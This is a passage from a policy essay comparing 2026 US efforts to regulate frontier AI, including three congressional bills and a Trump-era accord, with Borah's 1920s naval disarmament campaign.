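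The incidents and the companies' change of position explain this shift at least as well as pressure from voters does. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterms, so he may have been trying to remove an issue that Democrats were using against Republicans. If electoral pressure had been his main concern, he would probably have moved further after Republicans lost more than 40 House seats, but his speech on 19 November went the other way. He was addressing other governments, however, and may accept rules at home that he would reject from abroad. His task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

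The companies expected the election to matter. In early October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

### Three bills

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in Congress on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

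| Proposal | Sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to others, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

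None of these proposals is law. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. It emphasised audits, incident reports and uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The December proposals are stronger, but Maloy is their only Republican sponsor.

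The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what campaigners want, because it could limit the pace of development as well as the release of finished models. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would largely write into law the way the Trump administration already handles releases, so it would change less than it seems to.

Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. That would not necessarily hurt campaigners, since Borah benefited when a naval bill lapsed in March 1921.

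### Would Borah have recognised this?

Borah needed about seven months, but only twelve weeks passed between Amodei's essay and early December 2026. Twelve weeks after Borah introduced his resolution, his campaign would have looked like a failure, because a Senate committee had weakened the resolution and the House had passed a naval bill without any disarmament condition.

Borah had an advantage over AI campaigners because he asked for only one thing, a conference, which a member of Congress could support without deciding how many battleships the country needed. Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence, Warner a safety board, Schiff a system of approvals, and the Republican Josh Hawley mandatory testing. Any of these would do more than Borah's resolution did, but a senator can favour one and still vote against the rest. A closer equivalent would be a resolution telling the president to seek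 a joint limit with China. That would be easier to pass because it would not restrain AI development by itself.

Borah attached his demand to a bill that the president needed. Warner had no such bill, so one objection was enough to stop him. Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, and in early December members were considering stricter chip export controls as part of it. Campaigners could try to add an AI safety measure to the bill in 2027. Their opponents could try to use it too, as they did in 2025 when they sought to override state AI laws.

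AI restraint also has no equivalent of Charles Evans Hughes, who turned a general demand for disarmament into specific cuts. Clayton's task force has asked for audits, and Scott Bessent has discussed exchanging testing methods with China. Either man could become more ambitious, but he would need a president who wanted a limit. Harding at least had a reason to want one, since a treaty would let him claim success where Wilson had failed.

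Unlike Borah, AI campaigners have support from people who run the industry. The shipbuilders of the 1920s paid William Shearer to help prevent an agreement. The steel executives who approved of Hughes's cuts are a distant parallel, but they were suppliers with plenty of other customers and, unlike some AI executives, never warned that their own product might destroy civilisation. Katō Tomosaburō accepted limits on the fleet he ran because he expected to lose the naval race, whereas Amodei asked for limits while his company was ahead.

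This makes it hard to dismiss the warnings as ignorant, as admirals often dismissed those of the peace groups. It also gives the companies a large role in defining restraint. So far they have chosen evaluators, audits and a slower pace, and Amodei has rejected a pause. Senators can quote him both to support the SAFE AI Act and to oppose Sanders's ban.
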